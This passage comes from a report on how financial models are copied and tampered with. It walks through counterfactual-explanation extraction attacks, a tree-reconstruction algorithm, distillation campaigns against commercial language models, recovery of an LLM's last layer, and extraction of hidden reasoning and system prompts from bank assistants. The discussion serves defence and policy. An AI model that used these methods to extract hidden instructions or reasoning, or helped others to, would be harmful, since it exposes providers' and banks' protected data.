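Payment fraud is harder because making a payment look safer often means stealing less, whereas an attacker can add the word "asset" to an email without changing the malicious part. The feedback is also slower and less reliable. A bank may clear a payment at once but freeze the account the next day, so an answer that the ring recorded as "approved" may turn out to be wrong.

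Human review adds another complication, because two identical payments could get different answers. If a bank sends doubtful payments to an analyst, the outcome depends partly on the analyst's judgement and perhaps on a phone call to the customer. These would be the borderline payments that active learning selects.

A card payment may also pass through several checks, run by the shop, the card network and the bank. Suppose 150 of a fraud ring's 1,000 payments fail, 100 because the bank's fraud model refuses them and 50 because the accounts lack funds. A third of the refusals in the ring's training data then have nothing to do with the model it is trying to copy. This would badly hamper a competitor who wanted the bank's model. The separate fraud checks matter less to a fraudster, because a payment has to pass all of them and a copy of their combined behaviour would be enough.

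Delays in detecting fraud can also help the fraudster. A bank may not learn that an approved payment was fraudulent until the customer notices it on a statement and complains, perhaps weeks later. Until such complaints reach the bank's training data, the model may keep approving similar payments. Once the bank retrains the model, the ring's copy is out of date, and the ring has to collect new answers.

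## What explanations of credit decisions reveal about the model

A lender that refuses a credit application often has to explain why. The explanation helps the applicant correct a mistake or apply more successfully next time, but it can also help someone copy the model. Some forms of explanation make copying easier than others.

### What lenders must tell applicants

In the United States, Regulation B gives a lender 30 days after an application is complete to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal counts as "adverse action". America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that notice of a refusal must either give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can request them within 60 days.

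The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, calls for the principal reasons and states that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors that the lender scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. One accepted way to choose the reasons is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and list the largest shortfalls.

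Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if recent credit inquiries are among them. The lender must still give its own reasons for the decision.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises this as a duty to explain the procedure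 and principles, not to disclose the algorithm.

The court also suggested that a firm might satisfy the duty by telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to an application that would have changed the decision. American law does not require such explanations.

### Why counterfactuals leak more than decisions

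Suppose the example lender refuses an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.30 and two missed payments. The scorecard's weighted sum is 0.5, which gives a default probability of 0.62. The lender could tell the applicant any of the following:

| Message to the applicant | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|
| "Refused" | The weighted sum is zero or more |
| "Refused because of your debt ratio and missed payments" | Both inputs counted against this applicant |
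| "Refused, with a default probability of 0.62" | The sum is 0.5 |
| "Refused, but we would have approved a debt ratio just below 0.133" | The sum is zero at a debt ratio of 0.133 with two missed payments |

The last message gives a point on the decision boundary, which would otherwise take about ten queries to find. A refused applicant with one missed payment would learn that the limit was 0.400. The difference between the two limits, 0.267, is the effect of one missed payment, so the attacker can work out the whole decision rule from two refusals instead of about 20 queries.

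A fraudster may not need to know the whole rule. This applicant earns £3,000 a month and pays £900 on debts. The counterfactual shows that the applicant could qualify by cutting the payments to just under £400 or by earning slightly more than £6,750. A dishonest applicant could simply claim the higher income, which would work unless the lender checks payslips.

*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) proves that an attacker who can choose every input can copy the decisions of any linear model with just two counterfactuals, however many inputs the model has. The shortest route to a straight boundary is at right angles to it, and the weights set that direction. For the applicant above, the nearest point on the boundary is a debt ratio of 0.1444 and 1.9585 missed payments. The two changes, 0.1556 and 0.0415, have the same ratio as the weights, 3 and 0.8.

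In practice a counterfactual falls slightly beyond the boundary. The attacker therefore submits it as a new query and requests a second counterfactual, which falls equally far beyond the boundary on the other side. The midpoint between the two lies on the boundary. This exact method works only on a service that returns unrounded numbers for every input, such as 1.9585 missed payments, which no lender would give an applicant as advice.

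### Training copies on counterfactuals

For other types of model, an attacker can add counterfactuals to the training data for a substitute model, so that each query provides two examples with opposite answers. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) tested this attack on small neural networks, including one that predicted defaults among about 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users. The copy of that network reached a fidelity of about 97% with 100 queries and about 98% with 1,000. A copy trained on 4,948 answers without counterfactuals reached 88.5%.

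That comparison probably exaggerates the value of counterfactuals. The weaker copy was 77.9% accurate, but about 78% of the people in this data set did not default, so it may have just predicted that nobody would.

The attackers also had realistic records to use as queries. On census data, fidelity at 1,000 queries was 94% to 95% with these records, but only 84% to 86% with random inputs. Fidelity also rose when the attackers received several different counterfactuals per query. Offering applicants a choice of ways to qualify is therefore more helpful to them, but it also reveals more of the model's decision boundary.

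Wang and colleagues found that the boundary of a copy made with CF tends to fall halfway between a query and its counterfactual, although the real boundary is right next to the counterfactual. DualCF avoids this error by training the copy on each counterfactual and that counterfactual's own counterfactual, which lie at similar distances on either side of the real boundary. In tests that included two public credit data sets, DualCF made more faithful copies than CF with few queries, but the gap shrank as the number of queries grew.

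DualCF requires explanations of what would turn an approval into a refusal. Few approved borrowers need these, so a lender can block the method with little downside by explaining only refusals, a defence that Wang and colleagues themselves suggest.

### The Tree Reconstruction Attack

CF and DualCF produce approximate copies, but *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents an attack that recovers a tree model's decisions exactly. The attack requires a service that accepts a case and a permitted range for each input, then returns the nearest case within those ranges that gets a different answer, or reports that there is none.

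1. Start with a region that contains every possible input.
2. Query the case at the centre of the region and ask for its nearest counterfactual within the region.
3. If there is one, note which inputs changed. Split the region at their new values and put the parts on a list.
4. If there is none, every case in the region gets the same answer, so record that answer for the whole region.
5. Take the next region from the list and return to step 2, until the list is empty.

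In the paper's example, a model has two inputs, each between 0 and 1. The first query is (0.5, 0.5), and the service returns (0.5, 0.4). Only the second input has changed, so the model must have a split on that input at 0.4. The attack divides the square of possible inputs at that value. In the upper part it finds a split on the first input at 0.7, and it continues until every part has a single answer.

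The method suits trees because each test in a tree uses one input, so the decision boundaries are made of straight pieces parallel to the axes. A random forest's combined decision has boundaries of the same shape, and the attack can rebuild the forest as one large tree. This is also true of boosted trees, but Khouna and colleagues did not test any.

By the time the attack finishes, the service's responses have confirmed that no region contains a second answer. The copy is therefore functionally equivalent to the original, meaning it gives the same answer on every possible input. An attacker who runs out of queries early still has a usable tree, though it may be wrong in the unfinished regions.

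Every query either splits a region or completes one. If input i has sᵢ different split values, the number of queries is at most:

2 × (s₁ + 1) × (s₂ + 1) × … × (sₘ + 1) − 1

The attack needs at most 241 queries for a tree with two inputs and ten splits on each. With ten such inputs, the limit rises to about 52 billion. Khouna and colleagues write the worst case as O(∏sᵢ), the product of the split counts, or O((n/p)^p) if n splits are spread evenly over p inputs. They prove that no other attack that keeps dividing the input space in this way can offer a better worst-case guarantee relative to an attacker who already knows the tree and only has to confirm it.

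### How the attack performed

The experiments on single decision trees used five public data sets, including German Credit and default records for 29,623 credit card customers. The attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, the leaf-by-leaf search that Tramèr and colleagues devised. Its advantage was smaller for large trees trained on the two data sets with the most inputs. At any given number of queries, its copies were also more faithful than those made by CF or DualCF.

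Comparing the attacks by number of queries somewhat overstates the new one's advantage. PathFinding receives only the answer at a leaf, while each counterfactual query makes the service solve an optimisation problem and return the solution, so much of the searching happens on the owner's computers.

Khouna and colleagues tested random forests only on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal reoffending. A forest of 50 trees with about 9,150 nodes took 148 queries on average to copy exactly, and a forest of 100 smaller trees took 130. CF and DualCF reached at least 98% fidelity on the same forests, but used 3,000 queries.

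These numbers are very low, but COMPAS has only five inputs, three of which can take only two values, so even a huge forest cannot distinguish many cases. A lender's forest with 50 inputs could be far harder to copy, but the experiments do not show how much harder.

### What a refusal letter gives an attacker

The attack's biggest assumption is that the explanation service lets users confine the search to a region, which Magara and colleagues point out real services rarely do. The example lender would have to answer questions that no applicant needs answered, such as "What is the smallest change that would get this person refused, if the debt ratio stays between 0.10 and 0.13 and there is exactly one missed payment?"

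An online tool comes closer if it lets people hold some facts constant, such as their age, and see what else would have to change. But its answers might be approximate, in which case an exact copy of the model would no longer be guaranteed. CF and DualCF don't need exact answers. In Khouna and colleagues' tests, they mostly worked better with approximate counterfactuals, probably because these were more varied.

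A letter that gives four reasons for a credit decision reveals little about the model. If a scorecard has 12 inputs, there are 495 ways to choose four of them, so the choice gives at most about as much information as nine yes-or-no answers. The letter doesn't show where the boundary between approval and refusal is, or which change would be enough to cross it.

An attacker could still learn something about the model from a large collection of letters. If the lender lists the largest shortfalls, each letter shows that the applicant lost more points on the listed factors than on the others. Comparing letters to hundreds of varied applicants would gradually narrow down the weights. The credit score that must be disclosed may also help, because it could be one of the lender's inputs and the attacker might not otherwise know it.

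A person must be refused to receive a letter, but does not always have to submit a full application. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender that turns someone down after a prequalification request must send the same kind of notice. Other lenders usually cannot see these eligibility checks, which are the easiest way to collect reasons for refusal.

### Which parts of an explanation help

The reasons in a letter resemble a list of the most influential inputs. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara and colleagues tested how much such lists help an attacker. They used two common explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, which both rank inputs by their influence on a decision. LIME does this by fitting a simple model around one case, and it also reports the range, or bin, that each numerical value falls into.

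The researchers changed one part of an existing attack at a time, across 30 combinations of data set and model type. Using the ranking to decide which inputs to vary was no better on average than choosing them at random. Fidelity was 0.16 percentage points lower with SHAP's rankings and 0.64 points lower with LIME's. Individual results ranged from 15.4 points lower to 9.8 points higher, with no clear pattern.

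The edges of LIME's bins were more useful, raising fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points on a crop data set. On census income data, the data set closest to consumer credit, the effect ranged from −1.8 to +2.6 points.

But the bin edges contain no information about the model. By default they are quartiles of the data given to LIME, so an attacker with similar records can calculate them. In the 12 combinations where the service's edges had clearly helped, edges calculated from the attacker's own records worked just as well. The service's edges were noticeably better, by 5.4 points, only when the attacker's records covered fewer than half of the possible outcomes. A firm therefore gains little by hiding bin edges from an attacker who has enough similar records.

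These results suggest that a list of reasons adds little to what an attacker learns from the decisions themselves. None of the data came from lending, though, and the attack used rankings only to pick inputs.

Explanations that give exact amounts can reveal the model's weights. If a lender reported that raising the debt ratio by 0.05 had added 0.15 to the weighted sum, the applicant could divide 0.15 by 0.05 to get the weight of 3. *SoK*, a review of 25 studies, describes a similar result by Milli and colleagues. They showed that a single query to a linear model reveals all its weights if the service returns the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each input.

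### Risks to the people being explained

Explanations can also expose personal data. *SoK* includes 13 studies on model extraction, nine on membership inference and four on reconstructing private data, with one study counted twice. Membership inference means working out whether someone's record was in the training data, which for a credit model could reveal that the person had borrowed from the lender.

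Pawelczyk and colleagues tried to identify people in a model's training data using the distance between a person and their counterfactual. In their strongest reported case, on data about home equity loans, the attack identified 5.13% of those people while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In several tests on other data, it did little better than guessing.

An attacker may be able to reconstruct a person's private data even if the model was never trained on that person's records. Luo and colleagues sent their own inputs to commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM and learned how the explanations related to the inputs. They could then estimate another person's private data from that person's explanation report. A lender that stores detailed reports should protect them as carefully as credit files, because limits on API queries do nothing once someone has stolen a report.

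### Ways to reveal less

Lenders can make explanations less precise. The example lender could advise the applicant to reduce the debt ratio to 0.10 instead of naming the exact limit of 0.133. The advice would still work, but the applicant would have to cut monthly payments to £300 when just under £400 would be enough. The lender must also vary the margin, because an attacker who discovers a fixed one can use it to calculate the exact limit.

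American law limits how vague a lender's reasons for refusing credit can be. According to a 2023 circular quoted in JD Supra's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials*, a lender whose algorithm rejects someone because of their profession would probably break the rules by giving the reason as "insufficient projected income". The bureau withdrew that circular in May 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* also lists an earlier circular on complex algorithms. But NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the bureau did not dispute the content of what it withdrew, and the commentary on Regulation B still requires accurate, specific reasons.

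A stronger protection is to explain only real decisions about an applicant's own verified file. An attacker then can't submit thousands of invented applicants or choose the credit bureau's figures. But people who want to know where they stand before they apply can no longer try out different incomes or loan sizes. A fraud ring with several stolen identities could still collect a few explanations, and each counterfactual among them would reveal as much about the model as many plain decisions.

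Adding random noise to counterfactuals is less attractive in lending. If the noise moves the stated limit from £400 to £420, an applicant could follow the advice and be refused again. Noise in the list of reasons would conflict with the duty to name the factors the lender actually used. An attacker can also average out the noise by asking repeatedly, unless the lender always gives the same answer for the same file.

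The evidence that noise protects against model theft is mixed. According to *SoK*, one method of distorting image explanations changed the accuracy of stolen copies by less than one percentage point. Ezzeddine and colleagues had more success with differential privacy, a technique that adds measured randomness to limit what an output reveals about any one record. It reduced the fidelity of copies towards the level attackers reached without counterfactuals.

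Limits on repeat requests would affect few ordinary applicants, who rarely need more than one or two explanations. An exception for people who have corrected an error in their file would address the most obvious hardship. However, Aïvodji and colleagues warn that their attack is hard to detect through monitoring because it needs few queries, can send them all at once and can spread them across several accounts. Limits therefore work best when the lender also verifies identities (see "Limiting and detecting extraction at the API" for more on query limits).

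### The case for disclosure

An Austrian customer wanted a contract costing €10 a month. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), she failed the automated check despite having a good credit score. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that a court found Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the meaningful information that the GDPR requires. Without that information, she could not tell whether the company had used wrong data, confused her with someone else or applied a strange rule.

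Even a reason given without detail can expose a mistake. If the example lender's letter mentions missed payments, an applicant who has never missed one knows to check their credit file. The American commentary also requires lenders to name a factor such as "age of automobile" even when its connection to repayment is unclear. Applicants and regulators can then question factors that a lender might prefer not to disclose.

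European firms cannot avoid explaining credit decisions by declaring the model a trade secret. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ Judgement on Credit Scoring* describes an Austrian law that generally denied access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret. The Court of Justice held this general exclusion incompatible with the GDPR. As Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access* explains, a firm that claims secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's.

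That procedure is slow, but it lets someone independent check the explanation while the formula stays confidential. It also requires the firm to explain how a competitor or fraudster could use the information. They could usually do little with a letter listing four reasons. A firm would have a much better case for refusing to run a public tool that returns exact counterfactuals for any input.

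## Copying large language models by distillation

A bank's customer chat returns text rather than probabilities or approval limits, and anyone who saves enough of that text can train another language model to give similar answers. Researchers call this distillation. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A competitor can also use it without permission, usually by breaking the provider's terms of service.

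### From answers to a trained copy

In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model. Someone copying a bank's assistant would first write prompts that cover the skill they want, perhaps 10,000 varied questions about late payments. They would send these to the teacher and save its answers, along with any reasoning it wrote out first. After removing duplicates, refusals and obvious mistakes, they would fine-tune the student, a smaller model, by continuing its training on the saved examples.

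Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In fine-tuning, the student predicts each token of a saved answer from the text before it, and the training software adjusts its weights to reduce this total:

loss = −Σ ln q(tₖ | prompt, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Here tₖ is the teacher's k-th token, and q is the probability the student assigned to it. Suppose the teacher generated "You can defer one payment", and the student assigned "defer" a probability of 0.10. That token adds 2.30 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.80, the token adds 0.22.

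The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude, Anthropic's model, to mark answers against set criteria. A developer can use such marks for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training favours the ones that score well. This allows the student to learn from answers that the teacher did not write.

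Distillation copies skill on the kinds of task in the prompts, so a student trained on late-payment questions would answer a mortgage question about as well as it did before training. The quality of the copy also depends on the number of answers collected and the computing power available for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. Distillation does not copy the teacher's weights, and the student may have far fewer of its own. The teacher's safeguards may not carry over either, because a student cannot learn refusals from answers that contain none.

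Distillers particularly want the teacher's reasoning, because it shows how to reach an answer. Several providers therefore hide the full reasoning and show customers a summary. According to Xu (许) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, Anthropic tested the difference by training copies on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A copy trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the reasoning made the copy clearly worse, but it was still capable. Neither score shows how well the student performed before it was trained on Claude's output.

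### Recovering one layer of a commercial model

Distillation does not reveal the teacher's weights, but researchers have recovered some weights of commercial language models through their APIs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

A language model's last layer converts its internal state, a list of h numbers, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the state by a fixed table of weights, W:

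scores = W × state

Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the h columns of W. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the state has two numbers, and the columns are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A state of (2, 1) gives the scores (2, 1, 3), and a state of (0, 4) gives (0, 4, 4). The third score is always the sum of the first two. An outsider who notices this can tell that the three scores are computed from only two numbers.

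With more than h lists of scores from a real model, the same analysis reveals h and then the layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. The researchers found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found h for gpt-3.5-turbo, a model used in ChatGPT, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000.

The APIs did not return full lists of scores, so the researchers worked them out by combining a feature that let callers raise a token's score with one that returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens. After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make it harder. The attack recovered only one layer, so nobody obtained a working model this way. As a simple precaution, a bank that hosts its own language model can return token probabilities only to callers who need them.

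### The campaigns reported in 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of nearly 700 per account.

| Accused company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replies to political questions that would pass censorship |
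| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and the use of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and mixed them with other customers' traffic. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

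Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, matching observations from other firms. Some of the details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and used the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

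Other American companies have made similar complaints. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* covers a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini. It also covers a memo to Congress in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models.

On 30 September, OpenAI described a later campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators wanted the reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. They manipulated the models into reproducing it in readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, the number of users had reached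 15,000.

The 4,000 users sent an average of four prompts each over the two days. A limit on queries per account would have missed them, so a provider has to recognise that the accounts are acting together. The section "Limiting and detecting extraction at the API" covers academic work on such detectors.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, but was unsure whether all of it was connected. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told the outlet it was withholding further information for security reasons.

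The American government has made the broadest accusation. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Alibaba allegedly copied skills including customer service dialogue, which is the main outward-facing use of language models in banking.

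Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Among the models they list are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Among the models they list for Moonshot is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. These errors don't disprove the main accusation, but they make the advisory unreliable about which company copied which models, and when.

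### How much the copying contributed

China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the American accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Distillation is common, but that does not answer the allegation that the companies used fraudulent accounts.

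American critics mostly accept that the copying happened but question how much it mattered. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there was strong evidence Chinese companies were extracting capabilities from American models, but that distillation was far from the only factor in their progress. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before adding restrictions.

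The benefits of distillation are also uneven. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that a company can gain a lot in an area where it lacks a full training process of its own, but that most distillation is fairly harmless work such as cleaning up existing data.

The three agencies go much further and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak because the number of answers a company collected does not show how good its models would have been without them. The evidence for large-scale copying is much better than the evidence about how much it helped.

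### The providers' defences

Anthropic's first measures, in February, included software to recognise suspicious patterns, stricter checks on the types of account that distillers often used, and sharing information with other companies. It described a second set in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October. Xu divides these into three layers.

The first defence is **restricting access to reasoning**. Distillers had drawn out hidden reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot do this with two of Anthropic's newest models. Older models also cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. Distillers who already had older accounts may have been less affected.

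The second layer uses a two-stage classifier that separates suspicious requests from ordinary ones and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic says the classifier's false alarm rate is below 0.1%.

The third layer penalises repeated attempts. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false alarm rate below 0.1%. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

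Anthropic estimates that distillers extract 90% to 99% fewer hidden reasoning tokens with these methods in place. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that the number extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

Anthropic calls the evidence early. It can count only the extraction it recognises, so an undetected campaign would make the reduction look larger than it is. The measure also doesn't cover ordinary answers and summaries, from which a student model can still learn a good deal. A tenfold cut would still be a substantial improvement if it lasted.

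OpenAI instead measured its progress by attacking its own models. In the tests behind its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). OpenAI now discards hidden reasoning if someone edits an earlier message, and checks for leaks in the instructions that a model sends to other software. These results cover only the attacks OpenAI tried, and a distiller will look for others.

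These defences also cost the providers money. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. A provider that does nothing keeps those customers, and distillers can move to whichever model has the weakest protection.

### Copying a bank's assistant

A bank that fine-tunes a language model on its own records faces the same attack on a smaller scale. Suppose a competitor wants 10,000 answers from the bank's customer chat, which allows each user 50 questions a day. One user would need 200 days, but 100 users would need two. If customers have to log in, the competitor needs 100 accounts that have passed the bank's identity checks to finish in two days. A chat open to any visitor offers much less protection.

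The competitor would get an assistant that handles common questions in a similar way. That may not be worth the trouble, because a good general model given the bank's public web pages could probably handle many of the same questions.

A research model is a more attractive target. Suppose an investment bank sells clients access to an assistant trained on its analysts' notes. A client could ask 20 standard questions about each of 500 companies, train a student model on the 10,000 answers and cancel the subscription. The student model would reproduce the analysts' usual way of judging a company, but its assessments would go out of date when the companies next reported results.

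The text that the bank supplies to the model may be worth more than the model. This text includes the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. Many assistants also search the bank's documents and add relevant passages to the prompt, a process called retrieval. Someone who gets the assistant to repeat the instructions or passages obtains the original wording without having to train a model. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that large-scale distillers already face accusations of extracting hidden system prompts.

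If a lender's system prompt tells the assistant to refund late fees of up to £50 without asking a supervisor, a fraudster who learns this can claim £50 every time. A client who collects the passages that the research assistant retrieves gets the analysts' notes themselves, including any the bank meant for other clients.

Telling the model to keep its instructions secret is a weak defence, because a persistent user may find a way around it. The lender can enforce the refund limit in ordinary software outside the model, and write the prompt assuming that customers will eventually read it. For retrieval, the software should search only documents the user is allowed to see. The bank then has to maintain permissions on every document, and the assistant will sometimes fail to answer because the useful passage is in a document the user can't access.

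### What a bank inherits from its provider

A bank that rents a language model can do little to stop others distilling it, but it is subject to the provider's defences, some of which depend on who the customer is. Anthropic refuses commercial access to customers in China and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so the London arm of a Chinese bank could not rent Claude, regardless of its conduct.

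Other signs depend on how the customer uses the model. Anthropic looks for very high volume, repetitive prompts and a narrow focus. A bank that sends 50,000 loan agreements through the same prompt to extract the interest rate would show all three. The American agencies also advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, as a bank might when it starts a large project. As a simple precaution, the bank can tell the provider about the project beforehand.

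False alarms are rare but not negligible. If a bank sends a million requests a month and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, the bank loses 1,000 answers a month and may still have to pay for the requests. A bank's rate could be higher, especially if its staff often ask the model to explain its reasoning for an audit file.

The agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. For a bank suspected by mistake, this would be much worse than a blocked request, because its staff might rely on slightly wrong summaries of credit files without knowing that anything had changed. A bank can ask for a contract term that forbids such changes, and can check for them by regularly sending the model a fixed set of questions with known answers.

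Changes to the API can also break software that a bank has already tested. Anthropic warns customers that they may need to adjust programs that rewrite earlier messages, for instance to shorten a long conversation or change the available tools partway through. This could affect a bank that removes card numbers from earlier messages before sending a conversation back. If the bank falls back to an older model from the same provider partway through a conversation, that model may be unable to read the earlier reasoning.

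Hidden reasoning also makes agents harder to supervise. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and often see the first sign of a failing agent in them. This is a serious drawback for a bank that lets an agent work on customer accounts. The bank can record every action the agent takes and require approval for payments, but it may notice a mistake later than it would if it could see the full reasoning.

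If distillers use a bank's stolen AI key, the provider could think the bank is copying its model. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes criminals who used one stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider that suspected distillation might suspend the bank's account, which would also shut down the bank's customer chat. The bank would restore service faster if it used separate keys for separate systems and had already agreed with the provider whom to call.

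## Tampering with a model in use

Tampering changes the model a firm is using, which copying does not, and can make the firm approve bad loans or place bad trades until someone notices. It also goes further than evasion ("Training a copy on a model's answers, and using it to evade fraud checks"), where an attacker shapes one input at a time without changing the model.

The example lender's decisions depend on more than the scorecard's three numbers, so an attacker has several places to interfere.

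| What changes | Who might change it | Possible effect at the example lender |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the live model | Staff who maintain it | The weight on missed payments falls from 0.8 to 0.08 |
| The model file | An intruder who can write to storage | The server loads a different scorecard, or runs hidden code |
| Code and libraries around the model | Programmers, and outside authors of software components | Every debt ratio comes out at half its true value |
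| Data for retraining | Anyone whose behaviour becomes a training record | The next version underrates one kind of risky borrower |
| Documents a language model reads | Applicants, or staff who edit internal pages | The customer chat quotes a false refund limit |
| A rented model | The supplier | Summaries of loan files change from one day to the next |

Parameters are the numbers that control a model, including its weights and any settings its designers chose by hand.

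A rented model can change without an attack. A supplier may update a language model without changing its name, so a bank that tested a summarising tool in March could be using a different model in June. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version, but only until the supplier retires it.

### Two Sigma

Two Sigma, an investment manager in New York, trades on forecasts from computer models. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $90 million in penalties to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it had failed to control who could change the models. According to Investment Executive, many employees could alter the models' parameters without review or approval, and a couple of employees had pointed out the weakness in March 2019. The firm did not deal with it until August 2023.

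In September 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Jian Wu, a modeller at Two Sigma. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu had told the firm that these models produced their own forecasts, but the changes allegedly made them reproduce, in effect, the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

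Turning one model into a copy of another can distort a firm's trades even if the copied model is good. Suppose a firm averages two models' forecasts for a share. One model predicts a rise of 2% and the other a fall of 1%, so the average is a rise of 0.5% and the firm buys a little. If someone turns the second model into a copy of the first, the first model's forecast is counted twice and the average becomes 2%. A firm that buys in proportion to the forecast now buys four times as much.

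The SEC describes a similar effect at Two Sigma, where the size, concentration and frequency of trades departed from the intended strategies. Some clients lost at least $165 million, which the firm repaid. Other funds did better because of the changes, but their investors had taken risks that nobody had approved.

The alleged motive was pay. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, puts Wu's inflated year-end compensation at about $23 million. Prosecutors say Wu also tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm uncovered the scheme. The firm fired Wu in 2024. Wu was charged with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, but was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges,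 so no court had tested the allegations.

Nobody needed to break in or steal a key to change these models. In a filing that Bloomberg (2025) quotes, Wu blamed the firm, calling its poor controls "illustrative of the dysfunction at Two Sigma" and tracing them to a feud between its founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. This argument is self-serving, but the SEC's case against the firm supports the claim that controls were poor.

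### Poisoning a fraud model through its feedback

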